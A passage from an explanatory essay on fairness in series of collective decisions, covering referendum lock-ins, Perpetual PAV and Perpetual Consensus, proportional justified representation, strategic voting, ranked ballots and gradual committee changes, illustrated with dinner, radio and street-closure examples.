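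A referendum result that nobody may revisit for twenty years would violate the condition in another way. Britons who came of age after 2016 would have a vote in any new referendum, but they had none in 2016. Such a commitment could have won a stable majority then because they couldn't vote against it. Roessler and colleagues note that power consistency can express fairness to future generations, since it stops present voters from committing later ones to decisions they would oppose. Jefferson's complaint was similar. But excluding later voters isn't always wrong, since a treaty or a loan would be worthless if every new electorate could cancel it.

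Groups more often bind themselves through voting rules than by fixing decisions in advance. Roessler and colleagues also discuss a case of this kind. To illustrate, suppose a group of five will vote on one reform next year and another the year after. Two members oppose the first, two others oppose the second, and the fifth supports both. Each reform is worth 1 to a supporter and −3 to an opponent. By majority rule, both would pass by 3 to 2, leaving four members worse off. The group therefore votes 4 to 1 to require a two-thirds majority for any reform, and neither passes.

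This constitution looks sensible, but three of the five members prefer the first reform alone to neither, three prefer both reforms to the first alone, and four prefer neither to both. The two-thirds rule blocks the reforms only because the members chose between voting rules rather than between complete plans. If members had been free to propose any plan, a majority could always have replaced the current one with another.

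People could escape such cycles by choosing as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. A Roman with an equal chance of belonging to each group would value finishing the metro at (1 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.33, and preserving any ruins at (−0.5 + 2.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5, so everyone would agree to dig and preserve any ruins. British voters seem less likely to agree in this way on how long a referendum result should stand, because pensioners and students know which group is more likely to be alive when it expires.

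## Can a series of decisions be fair when preferences shift between them?

Suppose a club takes ten decisions in a year, and the same 60 per cent of members outvote the same 40 per cent every time. Each decision matches the majority's preference, but the minority gets none of the ten, when its proportional share would be four. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that a fixed group of 51 per cent is enough to produce this result. Congruence doesn't capture the problem, because it is measured one decision at a time.

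*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) illustrates the problem with five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so it seems fair to eat French food 60 per cent of the time. Lackner calls a rule that takes account of earlier decisions a perpetual voting rule, and later work often calls the subject temporal voting. One practical reason for using such rules is that people who always lose may stop taking part.

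### Who has a claim to a turn?

Fair shares are less obvious when tastes change. Suppose five friends eat together once a week for ten weeks. Each week three want French food and two want Indian, and the two are a different pair each time, so that every possible pair has one turn. Each friend therefore wants Indian food in four of the ten weeks. If the group always eats French food, everyone gets their way six times. If it eats Indian food in four of the weeks, because 40 per cent always want it, the friends get their way only 5.2 times each on average. Whether the outvoted 40 per cent have a claim to some of the decisions depends on whether the same people keep losing.

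The claim therefore has to belong to individuals, or to groups defined afresh from how people vote. Most of the theory uses approval ballots, on which voters mark every option they find acceptable. A group "agrees" in a round if all its members approve the same option. A common condition, proportional justified representation, sets a minimum number of rounds in which the winner must be an option that at least one member of the group approves. This minimum is the number of rounds in which the group agrees, multiplied by the group's share of the voters and rounded down.

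If the same two friends want Indian food for ten weeks, they have a claim to 10 × 2/5 = 4 weeks, so eating French food every week breaks the condition. When the pairs change, the same choice meets it. Any two friends agree in only four of the ten weeks, which gives them a claim to 4 × 2/5 = 1.6 weeks, rounded down to one, and at least one of them gets the food they want in nine weeks. Each friend also counts as a group of one, with a claim to two weeks, and gets the food they want in six.

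*Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, by Lackner and colleagues, attaches claims to types of voter rather than to individuals. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, usually over several years, and one of the paper's aims is to make all types equally well off in the long run. If the types were districts, a district would keep its claim even after everyone who lost the earlier votes had left, whereas it would lose any claim that belonged to those residents individually.

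### More weight for people who have lost

One of Lackner's rules, Perpetual PAV, gives a voter who has got her way *s* times a weight of 1/(1 + *s*) and picks the option whose supporters have the most total weight. It is an online rule, meaning it chooses in each round without information about later ones. Suppose Hugo, Lena and Max want French food in the first week, while Nora and Sam want Indian. From the second week on, Max wants Indian food too.

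| Week | Weight for French | Weight for Indian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 | Indian |
| 3 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.33 | Indian |
| 4 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.92 | French |

After four weeks, Max has got his way three times and the others twice each. Majority voting would have chosen Indian food in the last three weeks, which would have given Max four successes, Nora and Sam three each, and Hugo and Lena only one. Max's earlier successes still count after he changes sides, so his support adds little to the Indian side by week 4.

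A chair could exploit this rule. Suppose Max hadn't changed his mind, so that Indian food was about to win the second week by 2 to 1.5. Before the vote, the chair asks the friends two questions on which they all agree, which gives everyone two more successes. The three who like French food now have a weight of 1/4 each, or 0.75 together, and the other two have 1/3 each, or 0.67 together, so the group eats French food again.

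Lackner's Perpetual Consensus prevents this trick by reducing the weight of voters who win. After each decision, everyone gains 1 point of weight, and the winning voters together lose as many points as the group has members. If everyone wins, each person loses the point they gained, so the weights stay the same. Of the eight rules Lackner compared, only this one gave proportional results in simple cases, was unaffected by unanimous decisions and limited how many times in a row anyone could lose. The limit is high, since a member of a group of five could still lose nine times in a row. *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* (2021) adds that the weights take extra effort to implement and explain.

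No rule can guarantee much if people disagree all the time, because two friends who always want different things can't both win more than half the rounds. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) let preferences change in any way from round to round, but assume that small sets of voters nearly always have an option that suits them all. They show that a suitable rule can then make each person's share of lost rounds shrink towards zero as the series goes on.

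Majority voting does not guarantee that a series of decisions is fair. Suppose 21 colleagues choose between pizza and curry each week for ten weeks. One of them can never eat curry, a different two refuse pizza each week, and the other 18 accept either. Curry wins every week by 20 approvals to 19, so the person who can't eat it loses all ten times, even though no two colleagues refuse opposite dishes more than once. Under Perpetual PAV, pizza would win by the third week, and only the two people refusing pizza that week would lose. However, Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that simply favouring whoever has lost most often can still leave someone losing about half the time.

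### What proportionality costs

A majority has to give up some wins for a minority to get its share. If three friends always want French food and two always want Indian, ten French dinners satisfy a friend's preference 30 times in total, while six French and four Indian dinners do so only 26 times.

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) works out how large this loss can be. It assumes that the planner sees every ballot in advance, that every voter approves something in every round, and that there are at least as many rounds as voters. It compares proportional justified representation with a weaker condition, which guarantees only one round to any group entitled to one or more.

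A small example shows the difference. Suppose a radio station with 100 listeners plays one kind of music each day. Ten listeners love jazz, and each of the other 90 likes only a kind of music that everyone else dislikes. The table shows the highest total number of times that a listener hears music they like.

| Length of series | No condition | Weaker condition | Proportional justified representation |
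|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 days | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |

Over 1,000 days, the weaker condition gives only 90 days to minority tastes and lowers the total by 8 per cent. The stronger one gives each of the 90 listeners ten days and lowers the total by 81 per cent, however long the series lasts. Teh proves that the largest possible loss under the weaker condition always dwindles as the rounds come to outnumber the voters. Under the stronger condition, the best unrestricted total can still exceed the best proportional one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters, even with several times as many rounds as voters.

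These are worst cases, and most groups have more in common than the radio station's listeners. It is also debatable whether the loss counts against proportionality. Without any condition, the station would play jazz every day, and 90 of its 100 listeners would never hear anything they liked.

### Pretending to lose

A rule that compensates people for losing gives them a reason to pretend they have lost. Suppose three friends all like the same restaurant this week but will each want a different one next week. If they all approve it honestly, they start next week with equal weights. If one of them pretends to dislike it, the restaurant still wins, but he counts as having lost. He then has the most weight and gets his choice next week as well.

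Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, use a case like this to show that voters can gain by lying under Perpetual Phragmén, an online rule that always satisfies proportional justified representation. This rule treats each decision as a load that its supporters share, and picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lightest load. The same kind of lie can work under Perpetual PAV. But they prove that nobody can improve the current round's result by lying under either rule. To gain from a lie, the friend must be confident that the restaurant will win without him and that he will need the extra weight later. The less people can foresee what they and others will want, the less tempting such lies should be.

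Nobody has found a rule that is proportional in every case and also gives voters no reason to lie at any point in the series. Borodin and Lueger suspect that none exists but have not proved it. Taking turns comes close. If five friends take turns choosing the restaurant, nobody can gain by lying, and over ten weeks the two who always want Indian food choose four times. The result gets closer to proportional as the series gets longer. In a short series it can be far from proportional, since half the group may agree on everything and still have no turn before the series ends. Taking turns also ignores how many people share a wish, so one friend can choose a restaurant that the other four dislike.

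### When nobody knows how long the series will last

An approval ballot doesn't show whether an option is someone's favourite or just acceptable. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) study ballots on which people rank the options. They look for series of decisions that are proportional no matter how far down a ranking options count as acceptable, so that no one has to choose a cutoff.

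They prove that no online rule can always achieve this, even for people who never change their minds. Suppose four friends each have a different favourite restaurant but all rank the same pizzeria second.

If the four friends eat out twice, at least two of them won't get their favourite either time. If first and second choices count as acceptable, those two both accept the pizzeria in both weeks. They are half the group, so they have a claim to one of the two weeks. Since neither of their favourites is chosen, the group can only meet that claim by choosing the pizzeria at least once.

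If four friends eat out once a week for four weeks and only first choices count, each friend is a quarter of the group and has a claim to one week. Their four favourites fill all four weeks, so the pizzeria, which is nobody's first choice, must never be chosen.

An online rule has the same information in both cases during the first two weeks, so it makes the same choices and must fail in one of them. Whether the friends should compromise in those weeks depends on how many more dinners they will have.

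The standard is demanding. Four weeks with three visits to favourites and one to the pizzeria would not meet it, although the fourth friend has only had to accept a second choice. When the number of rounds is known, a rule from Hazon and colleagues gives a share to every group whose members agree in every round, and it needs no information about later preferences. The rule would suit one of their examples, a panel that ranks a language model's answers to a series of prompts for use in further training, if the panel knew how many prompts there were. But when preferences shift, many groups agree in only some rounds, and no rule can guarantee those groups even one round unless all the later rankings are known in advance.

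### Following every shift

Groups that follow their members' preferences too closely have the opposite problem. A committee that changed with every shift in opinion would keep losing experienced people. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) suggests that when several committees tie, voters might prefer the one that overlaps most with the current committee. Small changes in votes can also cause upheaval. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025) note in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* that under one well-known proportional rule, the entire committee can change when a single voter approves one more candidate.

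In *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees*, Dong, Frank and colleagues (2025) ask whether a group can move from one representative committee to another by replacing one member at a time. With *n* voters and *k* seats, they call a committee representative if every group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve the same candidate includes someone who approves a committee member.

Sometimes replacing a single member cannot turn one representative committee into another. In one construction, 27 voters elect three members, and a committee is representative if every group of at least nine voters who share a candidate includes someone who supports a member. Each member has three supporters, which leaves 18 voters who support no member. Every rival candidate has nine supporters, one who already supports a member and eight from the 18, and there is a rival for every such combination. The committee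 is representative because each rival's supporters include someone who supports a member. If a rival replaces one member, at least two voters lose the only member they supported, and ten of the 18 still support no member. One of those two voters and eight of those ten share a candidate, so they form a group of nine with no representative. Other representative committees exist, but reaching one requires replacing at least two of the three members at once. In a similar case with ten seats, at least nine members would have to be replaced at once.

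The change can always happen one seat at a time if the committees along the way need only represent groups twice as large. Dong and colleagues also show that, under the original standard, it is always possible to move one seat at a time between committees chosen by several common proportional rules.

Those results assume that the ballots stay the same while the committee changes. Kehne and colleagues let one voter's ballot change at each step. A simple method is to keep the committee until it no longer represents the voters, then swap members. To choose the swaps, they use a score in which a voter's first approved member counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. One changed ballot can move this score only a little, while each swap raises it by an amount that grows with the number of voters, so in a large electorate many ballots must change for each swap.

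This method favours incumbents, because when two committees would be equally representative, the one already in office stays. Kehne and colleagues also describe lotteries in which each committee's initial chance depends only on the current ballots. Suppose a change of ballots moves two candidates' chances of winning a seat from 50:50 to 51:49. A fresh draw would replace the present member about half the time. Instead, the lottery can let the first candidate keep the seat if she already has it, and give it to her 2 per cent of the time if the second candidate has it. Her overall chance is then 51 per cent, as required, and the seat changes hands only 1 per cent of the time.

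### When the decisions change the ballots

Kehne and colleagues assume that voters' ballots don't react to the committees chosen. According to Elkind and colleagues, other work on fair shares over time has studied preferences that stay fixed or change for outside reasons, unlike Parkes and Procaccia's model.

If a rule gives fair shares for every possible series of ballots, it also does so when its own decisions have affected those ballots. But the shares then depend on the rule. Suppose the town uses Perpetual PAV to decide each year whether to close the main street. The street stays open in the first year by 55 to 45. In the second year the 55 have a weight of 1/2 each, so closure wins by 45 to 27.5. After a year without cars, the fifteen swing voters now favour closure. Everyone has won once, so the weights are equal and closure wins again, by 30 to 20.

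The year of closure has turned the minority into a majority. While the street stayed open, closure had 45 supporters with a claim to four years in ten, but now it has 60, with a claim to about six. This may count in the rule's favour, because the town gets an experiment that a simple majority would have refused. But nobody could have worked out the fair shares in advance, because applying the rule changed them.

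Adapted preferences cause a worse problem. Suppose Nora and Sam eat so much French food that they stop minding it and start to approve it. The rule then records them as satisfied and reduces their weight, so the more completely people resign themselves to losing, the less influence they have. The rule also doesn't restore weight to people who come to regret winning. A Leave voter who came to think Brexit was a mistake would still have less weight in the next referendum because they won the first.

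Most of these models also keep the same voters throughout. Under Perpetual PAV, someone who joined the group yesterday would have a weight of 1, the same as a member who had lost every vote for ten years. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies a related problem, voters who miss some rounds.

Finally, the rules described here give every round equal weight. Lackner had companies, clubs and university departments in mind, and cautions that including every minority may not be desirable in high-stakes politics, especially where some opinions are extreme and harmful. Even in a town without extreme opinions, a minority could win four decisions out of ten, all about flower beds, and lose the vote on felling the lime trees, yet still have received its full share under the rule.
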